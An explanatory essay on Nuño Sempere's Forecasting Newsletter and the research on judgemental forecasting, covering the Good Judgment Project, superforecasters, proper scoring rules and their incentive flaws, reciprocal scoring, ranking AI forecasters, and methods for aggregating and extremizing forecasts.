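# Nuño Sempere's Forecasting Newsletter and the science of prediction

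## The newsletter and the research tradition it followed

The forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere has written the *Forecasting Newsletter*, a digest of forecasting platforms, prediction markets and research on prediction, since April 2020. Its subject is judgemental forecasting, in which people give numerical probabilities for events such as election results, wars or epidemics, and somebody later checks them against what happened. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, did much to turn it into an experimental science. His Good Judgment Project, which ran from 2011 to 2015, identified a small group of unusually accurate volunteers, the "superforecasters". Many of the platforms and studies that Sempere has followed grew out of that project or respond to it.

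### Sempere as forecaster and researcher

According to his forum profile, Sempere studied mathematics and philosophy and dropped out. He began forecasting on CSET-Foretell and on Good Judgment Open, a public platform that grew out of Tetlock's work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre in Washington, set up CSET-Foretell to inform US policy. Sempere then did most of his forecasting with Samotsvety, a team that won the CSET-Foretell competition. The profile quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who rated the team about twice as good as the runner-up.

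Sempere worked as a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a nonprofit that builds tools for estimation. There he programmed Metaforecast, a search engine for predictions from many platforms. Reletter's *Forecasting*, a directory entry for the newsletter, lists him as the current head of foresight at Sentinel. Sentinel describes itself as an open-source intelligence organisation, which means it works from public information. Its forecasters watch for events that could grow into global catastrophes and publish a weekly brief.

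Sempere reports on a field in which he also competes, builds software and raises money. He disclosed some of these interests from the start, putting "c.o.i." (conflict of interest) beside items about Foretold, a platform he had ties to.

### The course of the newsletter

Sempere's first *Forecasting Newsletter* (2020), dated 30 April, promised "at least five more iterations" and was addressed to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It went through the forecasting platforms one by one, listed news stories, many of them about failed coronavirus forecasts, and ended with older or longer reading under the heading "Long Content".

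The newsletter was no longer strictly monthly by the end of 2022. Sempere (2023) covered two months at once in *Forecasting Newsletter for November and December 2022* and asked readers which interval they preferred. He also told them that only 1.6% of subscribers paid, and that he was growing more ambivalent about continuing as he came to value his time more highly. According to his forum profile, he later stopped for that reason, after the newsletter had gained a few thousand subscribers.

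The newsletter resumed with *Forecasting newsletter* (2024), the June 2024 issue, which came out in early July, and numbered issues followed in 2025. These contained more opinion. *Forecasting newsletter #4/2025* (2025) opens with the topics that felt "most alive" to Sempere that month. He complained that the two largest prediction markets were drifting towards sports betting, and he assessed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. He thought the scenario was "pretty neat" but expected unknown factors to make 2030 look different. He also pointed out that the top forecasters among its contributors expected much faster progress and greater danger from AI than the median top forecaster did.

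The same issue names Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, as the newsletter's sponsor. The funder had long supported the wider field. Its *University of Pennsylvania* grant page records $500,000 to Tetlock in March 2016, and it later made forecasting a separate programme, under a lead who joined in August 2023. On 17 April, Sempere (2026) reported in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* that a grant related to the newsletter would not be renewed, and that he felt "a bit more free to speak now". This suggests that the money had restrained him somewhat, although he had criticised the funder's spending and its forecasting in 2022.

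In that April issue Sempere also explained the change in style. After years of compiling facts about the field, he had concluded that readers were most interested in his opinions, which he also found most worth writing. He was again unsure whether to continue, and asked for paid subscriptions as a signal. At least one more issue appeared. In late November 2026 Reletter counted 64 issues. The latest it listed was "III/2026", then about six months old, whose title mentions vignettes from his life, "romance math" and cheap Chinese watches.

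### How Sempere handled research

The early issues explained studies at some length. In the May 2020 *Forecasting Newsletter*, Sempere defined "Long content" as material likely to stay relevant for years, regardless of when it was published. One entry was a decades-old paper by the psychologist Paul Slovic on how experts use information. Slovic gave eight professional horse-race handicappers a list of 88 facts about past performance and let each choose the 5, 10, 20 or 40 they most wanted. On average, their predictions were as accurate with five facts as with forty, but their confidence rose steadily as they received more facts. Sempere's excerpt included the individual results, in which three handicappers got worse with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same.

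A second experiment in the same entry asked stockbrokers and graduate students to rate 64 securities. The researchers fitted a model to each person's ratings to see which facts had influenced them. The brokers' own accounts of what they had weighed matched the models poorly. Sempere added one line saying he had informally replicated the finding, but he gave no data, so the remark is evidence of little more than that he took it seriously. Beside the entry were extracts from a CIA handbook on intelligence analysis. He said he had read three chapters of it and observed that forecasting sometimes looked like a reinvention of that older craft.

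By the summer of 2022, Sempere had moved his research coverage to a section called "Blog Posts and Research", where he wrote shorter summaries and gave more verdicts. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, had published a report on how US intelligence agencies could adopt probabilistic forecasting. Sempere recommended it as a short introduction and liked its interviews with policymakers, who tended to welcome explicit probabilities. He also listed two apparent errors. The report described Good Judgment Open as "open source", but he could not find its code anywhere. It also described the Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform inside the British government, as a success, but sources he did not name had told him that its questions tended to be inoffensive and would not improve decisions.

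The notes had shrunk again by the end of 2025. In *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025), most entries under "Research and articles" are a line or two long. One reports that AI forecasters had beaten ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, and adds that its human forecasters might not have had strong incentives. Another links to a writer's argument against some research from the Forecasting Research Institute, Tetlock's later organisation, without summarising it. Issues like this one serve as an index to the literature, and readers have to open a study to judge whether it holds up.

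Sempere had turned his attention to how forecasts are used. In that issue he described a "Cassandra problem", in which a correct prediction has no effect unless somebody uses it to make a decision. He returned to the problem in an early 2026 newsletter essay, *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, which proposed funding commitments that take effect once a trusted forecast of some disaster passes a set level.

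### Scoring a forecast

The research tradition begins with a way to measure how good forecasts are, because whether anyone should act on them depends on that. A probability forecast is a stated chance, from 0% to 100%, that a precisely defined event will happen by a given date. A question resolves when its answer is known and forecasts on it can be scored. Unlike "Will relations between two countries worsen?", the question "Will either country recall its ambassador by 31 December?" can resolve cleanly.

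A single forecast can rarely be called right or wrong, since an event given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Researchers therefore look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. At an Oxford workshop in June 2022, an Open Philanthropy staff member presented the record of the organization's predictions about its own grants. Sempere pointed his readers to a calibration failure at the top of the scale, where events that staff had given 95% had happened around 60% of the time.

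Calibration takes a lot of data to establish. If events given a 70% chance happen 60% of the time, it takes roughly a hundred independent questions before the gap reaches two standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. It matters just as much that the questions are independent. After the US elections of November 2022, several writers ranked forecasting platforms by their accuracy, and one put the platform Metaculus first. Sempere was reluctant to conclude much, because the results of races in the same election are correlated. A platform that leans Democratic will look skilful in any year when Democrats do well.

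Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards calibration and also the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

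Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Brier's original version, which the Good Judgment Project also used, adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome. For a yes-or-no question, the 70% forecast is also a 30% forecast of "no", so when the event happens the score is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. This version runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the other version's score, so always saying 50% scores 0.5. Percentage improvements are the same in both, but a reader who compares raw scores from two studies has to know which version each used.

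### The Good Judgment Project

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock gathered forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the experts predicted less accurately than simple statistical rules. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, opened a tournament to find out whether anyone could do better. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions of interest to intelligence analysts. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams.

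The questions were narrow and mostly resolved within a year. Early on, IARPA asked whether the six-party talks on North Korea would formally resume in 2011 and whether Serbia would become an official candidate for the European Union by the end of that year. Over four years, it put nearly 500 questions to thousands of volunteers. The volunteers needed a university degree to take part and scored above average on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, so they were not representative of the public.

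According to *Superforecasting* (2015), the popular book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The control was a simple average of other volunteers' forecasts. IARPA then dropped the other teams. The project's margins include the effect of its statistical method for combining forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to learn what helped the forecasters themselves.

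Training had a modest, repeatable effect on accuracy. The module took under an hour and taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) compared trained and untrained volunteers in each of the four years and found that the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better. That is a large improvement for such short training, though the participants were capable people who had chosen to forecast.

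Working in teams helped more. Some volunteers forecast alone, while others shared information and argued in online groups. *Superforecasting* reports that the teams were 23% more accurate after the first year. Members could see one another's reasoning and numbers, so part of the gain may come from copying the best-informed member, though that may not matter to an organisation that just wants accurate forecasts.

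After the first year, the project selected the most accurate 2% or so of its forecasters, sixty people, as superforecasters and put them into five teams of twelve. They pulled further ahead in the second year, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if their scores had been due to luck. In later years, about 70% of superforecasters kept their rank from one year to the next. The researchers could not separate the causes as cleanly here, because the chosen forecasters also received a flattering title and exceptionally able teammates. Their improvement reflects these advantages as well as the talent that got them picked.

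### Superforecasters and experts

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified material. The columnist David Ignatius published the figure in the *Washington Post* in 2013. Gavin Leech and Sempere's Samotsvety colleague Misha Yagudin traced the evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and concluded that the claim was misleading. The study behind it compared the Good Judgment Project's best statistical combination of forecasts with prices on an internal prediction market where analysts traded, apparently in low volumes. When the project's volunteers traded on their own market, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the 30% advantage therefore seems to come from the method of combining forecasts.

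The result is still valuable because amateurs using public information had matched professionals with access to secret information. But it does not justify assuming that generalists will beat specialists in any given field. Leech and Yagudin found just one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts on equal terms, and the forecasters' lead in that study was small.

During the pandemic, Sempere reported evidence both for and against forecasters' skill as it came in. Metaculus ran a series of short contests in 2020 between its users and infectious-disease experts, and his review of that year says that the users generally did better. The May 2020 issue included a caveat that on one question, many users had correctly guessed that a data update would come late, and had forecast how the question would resolve as worded instead of the course of the epidemic. His first issue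 described a failure on Good Judgment Open, where forecasters, including superforecasters, extended the previous week's US test numbers in a straight line and missed a surge until the day before it came.

Another objection is that even if generalists forecast more accurately than experts, that accuracy may have limited value. In the summer of 2022 Sempere recommended an essay by the forecaster Ege Erdil, who used earthquakes as an example. Someone who knows only how often earthquakes strike might match or beat a seismologist's forecasts, and that would be enough for an insurer. But anyone who wanted to make earthquakes rarer should still ask the seismologist, who knows what causes them. Forecasting tournaments mainly measure knowledge of how often events happen rather than what causes them.

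The last section of Sempere's review of 2020, "The Last Superforecaster", covered Good Judgment Inc. and Tetlock's research group. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, was using its open platform to find new superforecasters and selling their predictions as a proprietary service. Tetlock's research group had entered a new IARPA tournament on what would have happened had events gone differently. Sempere complained that there was otherwise little good public information on what they had been doing, and he referred readers to a single long magazine article. He also thought that the software behind Good Judgment Open had changed relatively little, while Metaculus and others let people forecast a range of values, such as for next year's unemployment rate, instead of a yes or a no.

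Sempere was then the top-ranked forecaster on CSET-Foretell and saw these faults as a competitor, but the complaint about secrecy has force whoever makes it. The project released its tournament data, so outsiders can still test its findings on training and teams. A company that sells forecasts has less reason to publish a full record of its misses, and without that record, its customers rely largely on results from 2011 to 2015.

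## Scoring rules and what they reward

A scoring rule both evaluates forecasters and gives them an incentive. People who care about their score will report whichever number they expect to score best. An organiser who wants honest probabilities therefore needs what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

### Why the Brier score is proper

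Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The first term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is best. Someone who believes 60% expects a score of 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.40 by saying 100%.

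Some rules that look reasonable fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. On whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average, but an answer of 5% earns 0.80. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This score is also proper, and higher is better. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen scores −4.6, and one who gives it 99.9% scores −6.9, while their Brier scores would be almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998.

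### Prizes for the top places

Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts when forecasters want the best expected score, but many contests pay only the winners. Suppose ten people answer one question for a single prize, which the organisers split if there is a tie. Nine report 60%, and the tenth also thinks the probability is 60%. Reporting 60% would earn the tenth forecaster a tenth of the prize. Reporting 100% would give them a 60% chance of the whole prize, because they would have the best score if the event happened. Their expected winnings would be six times higher, although their expected Brier score would be much worse. A report of 61% would work just as well, but if the rivals reason the same way, each has to report a more extreme probability than the others.

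In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021), which developed a November 2020 post titled *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, Sempere and Lawsen estimated how much distorting forecasts helps in small tournaments. They simulated a forecaster who knew the true odds and competed with 30 others on five questions, each about an uncertain quantity. Forecasting honestly, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Distorting one forecast raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting a single forecast helped much less in tournaments of more than about ten questions. The figures depend on how skilled the simulated rivals were.

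Some contestants behave this way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who had arranged their answers to maximise the chance of coming first. The title of superforecaster can have the same effect as a cash prize. Forecasters on Good Judgment Open could earn it by finishing in the top 2% with more than 100 predictions, and aiming for that threshold is different from trying to be as accurate as possible.

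Adding questions to a forecasting contest does not always make honesty the best way to win, though many organisers assume it does. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves this. In one of its cases, a forecaster knows which way each event is 90% likely to go, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she reports 90%, she wins when more than 70% of the events go as she expected. If she reports 70%, she wins when more than 60% do, so she gives up some accuracy to protect her lead. The benefit can be tiny. With 32 events, honesty would lose her fewer than one contest in a thousand. The paper also shows that two contestants will stay close to honest if each is unsure enough about the outcomes and about how good the other is.

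Sempere and Lawsen proposed replacing fixed prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Forecasters would then want to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of coming first. The number of tickets is hard to set. If a good score earns only a few more than an average one, forecasters have little reason to work hard, and if it earns far more, they are again tempted to gamble. They also suggested keeping the winners anonymous, so that reputation would not act as a second prize.

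### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

Forecasters can also improve their score by choosing which questions to answer. If a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.09, answering a question with a true probability of 50% will probably make that average worse, because the expected score is 0.25 even for someone who knows the probability. Sempere and Lawsen showed that this forecaster should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen the average whatever happened. The rule therefore discourages people from answering the most uncertain questions, which may be the ones where a decision-maker most needs help.

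Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell reduced this problem by scoring forecasters relative to the crowd. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which makes the software for both platforms, defended the approach in a comment on the 2020 post, arguing that it sends people to questions where they think they can improve on the crowd. When another reader asked what was wrong with steering people towards the crowd's mistakes, Sempere gave the example of a question about whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail within months. The difference between 0% and 3% matters a great deal to people living downstream, but correcting the crowd from 3% to 0% improves a Brier score by only 0.0009. A forecaster who wants a high average lead over the crowd does better to skip such questions. Sempere had tried paying more for important questions on Foretold. The developer agreed that the dam was a good example of imperfect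 incentives, but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem than which questions they picked.

Adding up points across questions creates the opposite incentive, to answer everything. One of the paper's authors, himself in the top 50 on Metaculus, thought that a newcomer in 2021 could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's median on every question. At least one of the ten highest-ranked users had a worse record per question than the crowd. People who copy the crowd seldom come back to update, so their old forecasts slow its response to news. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

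### Questions that resolve early

The most serious flaw that Sempere and Lawsen described was in how Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell averaged each forecaster's daily scores over the life of a question. If the event happened early, the average covered only the days up to then, so early forecasts counted for far more than they would have if the question had stayed open for its full term.

Their example is a question that stays open for a year, about an event with a 10% chance of happening after two weeks and no chance of happening later. A forecaster reports q for the first two weeks and 0% from then on. If the event happens, the score is (1 − q)². If it does not, those two weeks make up only 2/52 of the average and the score is (2/52)q². The expected score is

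0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52)q²

This is lowest when q is about 74%, so someone who believes 10% does best by saying 74%. Dividing by the question's planned length, even when it resolves early, fixes the problem. Both parts of the formula then have weight 2/52, and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus already did this, but this confused new users who were right about an early event and received a small score.

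There is less evidence that the flaw changed what people forecast. Sempere and Lawsen pointed to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's probability began too high and then fell. They did not think anyone had planned this, and a single question cannot establish a pattern. Misha Yagudin, Sempere's teammate, acknowledged a related motive under a question about antitrust suits. He wrote that a "yes" would earn him many points, while a "no" would probably come only years later, when he no longer cared.

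Good Judgment Inc. told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the matter during the original IARPA tournament, where the other participants voted against a correction, and it used a proper rule on the internal platform for its superforecasters. The faulty rule still helped determine who ranked highest on Good Judgment Open, and therefore who could become a superforecaster. The flaw may also have made extremizing (moving a combined forecast away from 50%) look better than it was, though Sempere and Lawsen guessed that this effect was small.

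### Rare events

Even a proper scoring rule can take decades to separate a good forecaster from a bad one. In a 2023 essay, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere imagined a world with a 2% annual chance of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%.

In a quiet year, the forecaster who says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.02² = 0.0004, and the one who says 0% gets a perfect zero. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, the 2% forecaster has the better expected score, but only by (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 a question. The chance of 20 quiet years in a row is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, and in that case the 0% forecaster has the better record for the whole period. Sempere wrote that the 2% forecaster would still have the worse record when the catastrophe came, after 50 years on average. Under the Brier score,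 that is true only until the catastrophe is scored. The 2% forecaster then gets 0.9604 and the 0% forecaster gets 1, and the difference of 0.0396 cancels the lead from 99 quiet years.

The logarithmic score would penalise the second forecaster much more, with an infinite penalty for a flat 0%. Metaculus prefers it to the Brier score partly because it is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% and above 90%. But under any rule, the penalty comes only when the catastrophe happens, so an organiser who picks forecasters by their record after 20 years will probably pick the wrong one. Sempere worried that people who do well on short-term questions learn to predict no change, and that this habit works until it fails badly.

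### Scoring forecasters against each other

When an answer will come too late to be useful, organisers can instead score people on how well they predict one another. Sempere encountered a version of this on Replication Markets, where volunteers predicted whether published studies would hold up when other researchers repeated them. Each round began with a survey, and he explained in the May 2020 issue of the newsletter that survey participants were forecasting the result of the later market rather than the truth about the study. He had been forecasting as well as he could when he realised that he would sometimes "be punished" for improving the group's forecast, particularly if he knew something the others did not.

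In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, developed the idea into a formal method for forecasting things nobody can ever check, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the method in 2022.

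The method relies on what forecasters expect of each other. If I think the other group will research a question carefully and report its best estimate, my best guess at its answer is my own best estimate. But if I expect the others to be lazy, I should be lazy in the same way. Karger and colleagues imagined three people predicting deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero, or all three could repeat a figure from a quick search, and none would gain by deviating alone. Lazy answers are no longer worthwhile if everyone knows that at least one participant always researches the question carefully, and if everyone also expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

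Their first study tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did resolve. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for prizes based on Brier scores, to compete for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), or to forecast with no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no incentive. When the researchers counted the whole range that each person had forecast, not only the middle estimate, Brier scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring, at −0.61 against −0.51.

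This is good evidence that predicting a panel of experts can motivate people as well as predicting events does. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the real outcomes, which tied the reciprocal group's target to those outcomes. On a question that never resolves, neither group's forecasts would be tied to a real outcome. The study also paid only the five best forecasters in each scored group, so its Brier condition had the usual distorted incentives of a contest that rewards only the top places.

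In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters in the second study estimated US Covid deaths with and without each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams could not communicate with each other, yet they ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected the combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save over 40,000 lives that year. Their combined forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the true figure was just under 379,000.

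The two teams may have agreed because they had read the same research. Scott Alexander made this point in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, writing that a forecaster might just find the best paper on Covid policies and report its results. He was excited about the method overall, but thought it lacked the obvious resistance to bias that prediction markets have. In an anonymous survey after the second study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes submitted forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

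The objection is most serious for a forecaster with private information, who does best to ignore that information if the other group is unlikely to have it. Karger and colleagues answered that large teams make this rare. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes they search independently and recognise the fact's importance when they find it. The calculation doesn't help a forecaster with an unpopular theory, because the other team may already know the theory and reject it.

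### Paying people to share what they know

Reciprocal scoring discourages forecasters from using private information. In ordinary competitions, where forecasters earn points or money for beating others, they have a reason not to share it, because every useful comment helps a rival. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten leading forecasters on Metaculus left comments on 21% or fewer of the questions they answered. Competition may not explain this, since writing comments also takes time. A top-ten forecaster gave stronger evidence, reporting that they had come to comment less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share".

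Competitors might also spread false information. On the betting site PredictIt in 2017, the price of a bet on Senator Debbie Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to a low of 63 after a little-known group published a dubious poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of her. Sempere and Lawsen did not consider this an urgent problem for forecasting platforms, where other users could see a forecaster's actual probabilities and challenge a bad argument.

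One remedy is to score a team on its joint forecast. Members then gain by sharing information with each other, though they still have reason to withhold it from other teams. Sempere and Lawsen also proposed a rule that pays each person partly for their own accuracy and partly for how much the whole group improves on the organisers' starting estimate. The payments have to go directly to forecasters. If the organisers use the scores to divide a fixed prize, a better-informed rival again takes a larger share, and the reason to cooperate disappears. Without a fixed prize, a sponsor cannot know the total cost in advance, which makes the rule hard to fund.

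Metaculus has since changed its scores, and *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023) explains why. The new Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's. Metaculus credited Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind it. The yearly rankings fill in zeros for anyone with fewer than 40 questions, to stop people from ranking highly after a few lucky answers. However, the Peer scores on each question add up to zero, so sharing information that helps other forecasters still lowers one's own score.

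In 2024, Metaculus decided to divide tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score. Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, applied the change to past tournaments and found that it would have cut the winner's average share from 41% to 21% and raised the top ten's combined share from 61% to 73%. Metaculus calls the system "essentially proper" if there are enough independent questions. Weaker forecasters still have some incentive to gamble because a negative total earns nothing, so an even chance of +10 or −10 is worth more than a certain zero.

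### Ranking AI forecasters

Paleka and colleagues applied these criticisms to benchmarks that rank language models, whose developers also compete for first place. They cited Sempere and Lawsen for the finding that contestants can gain by gambling even when questions are independent, and argued that correlated questions make the problem worse. For example, many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a model that treated one candidate's victory as certain would do very well or very badly on all of them together.

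Paleka and colleagues illustrated how overconfidence can win a forecasting ranking with a hidden coin toss that gives every event in a set either a two-thirds or a one-third chance of happening. The honest forecast for each event is 50%, which earns a logarithmic score of −0.69. A model that always forecasts 67% averages −0.64 if the chance is two-thirds and −0.87 if it is one-third, and a model that always forecasts 33% has the reverse results. Both have a worse expected score than the honest model, but with enough events one of them almost always comes first, so the top-ranked model may owe its place to overconfidence. Paleka and colleagues had no proof that current models benefit in this way, and noted that many are too inconsistent to stick to one bet. They recommended testing models over several periods with different starting dates, so that no single election or crisis could decide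 the ranking.

They also criticised averaging Brier scores over very different kinds of questions. In their example, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A model that predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% on every coin toss averages about 0.125. A model that gives 5% on every rare event but improves its coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. The second model ranks higher because lower Brier scores are better, though the first might be far more useful to someone worried about disasters.

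Finally, a proper rule rewards honest forecasts only if the organisers record the outcomes correctly. Paleka and colleagues considered questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If 5% of the questions are mistakenly resolved the wrong way, a model with perfect estimates of those probabilities would get a better expected logarithmic score by limiting its forecasts to between about 9% and 91% than by reporting its estimates unchanged.

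## Combining forecasts from people and from AI systems

Aggregation means combining several people's forecasts into one number. Nobody knows in advance which forecaster will be right, and a combined forecast usually has a better record than most of its contributors. In a tournament Scott Alexander ran on his blog, the simple average of all the forecasts scored at the 95th percentile, as he reported in *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024). Metaculus publishes a median of its users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. According to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, this median has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016.

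### Why averaging works

Suppose three forecasters give an event a 10%, a 20% and a 60% chance. The mean is 30%. If the event does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.137, while the mean forecast scores 0.09. If the event happens, their scores average 0.537 and the mean forecast scores 0.49. The mean forecast does better by 0.047 in both cases, because of a general rule:

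Brier score of the mean = average Brier score − variance of the forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean, here (0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3²)/3 = 0.047. Because the variance cannot be negative, the mean never scores worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and it improves on them most when they disagree.

On a single question, the mean can still be less accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Here, the 10% and 20% forecasts are more accurate than the mean if the event does not happen. But different people make the worst mistakes on different questions, and over many questions few individuals avoid such mistakes as consistently as the mean does.

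Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### The median and the geometric mean of odds

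The median is the middle forecast, 20% in the example, and does not depend on how extreme the other forecasts are. If the third forecaster said 99% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 43% but the median would stay at 20%. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reported its groups' forecasts as medians.

Another method works with odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. To find the geometric mean of n forecasters' odds, multiply the odds together and take the nth root. The three forecasts have odds of 0.111, 0.25 and 1.5, so the calculation is

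(0.111 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 0.347

Converting back to a probability gives 0.347/1.347, or about 26%.

This method gives a lot of weight to confident forecasts. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% moves it less than one percentage point but cuts the odds by a factor of ten. The extra weight helps when a confident forecaster has good information, but it is dangerous when they are reckless. If the third forecaster said 99%, the combined forecast would jump to 58%, and a single forecast of 0% would make it 0% whatever the others said.

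Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, argued for the method in *When Pooling Forecasts, Use the Geometric Mean of Odds* (2021). One advantage is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose everyone learns a fact that is twice as likely to be true if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster should double their odds. The geometric mean then doubles too, and the combined forecast becomes 41%, whether the forecasters update before their forecasts are combined or the organiser updates the combined forecast afterwards. The ordinary mean gives 42% if the forecasters update first and 46% if the organiser updates afterwards.

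### The argument for extremizing

An average of forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest, even when the combined evidence justifies a number outside that range. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Every kind of average gives 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so if the pieces are independent, someone who had all three would multiply the odds by 12.7 and reach 93%. Each forecaster was right to say 70% given what they knew, but averaging doesn't account for the group having more evidence than any one member.

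Extremizing moves a combined forecast away from 50% to correct for this, usually by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. In the earlier example, a power of 1.5 changes the odds from 0.347 to 0.204, which lowers the forecast from 26% to 17%. If the three forecasters had started at 50% and had entirely separate evidence, the right power would be 3, which gives 4%. If they had all read the same reports, their agreement would add no new evidence, and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. Most groups share some of their evidence, so the organiser has to estimate the right power from past questions.

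The usual method of extremizing also assumes that 50% is a sensible starting point. Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and three people each find separate evidence that raises their forecast to 20%. Together, their evidence justifies about 56%. Raising the odds of their average to the power 1.5 instead lowers the forecast to 11%. Extremizing can also make the combined forecast less accurate when forecasters have already exaggerated their views to win a prize.

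Baron, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues gave another argument in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Someone whose evidence justifies a forecast of 98% can guess far too low but at most two points too high. Random errors therefore pull the mean towards 50%, even when everyone has the same evidence. The median does not have this problem, so it needs less correction.

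### What the Good Judgment Project gained

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the project combined its volunteers' forecasts. The project gave more weight to people who had good records and updated often, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100% by an amount that depended on how diverse and sophisticated the group was. The combined forecasts did at least as well as the best superforecasters. They were about as accurate as someone who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time, which gives a Brier score of about 0.065. The project beat the rival university teams by 30% to 70%.

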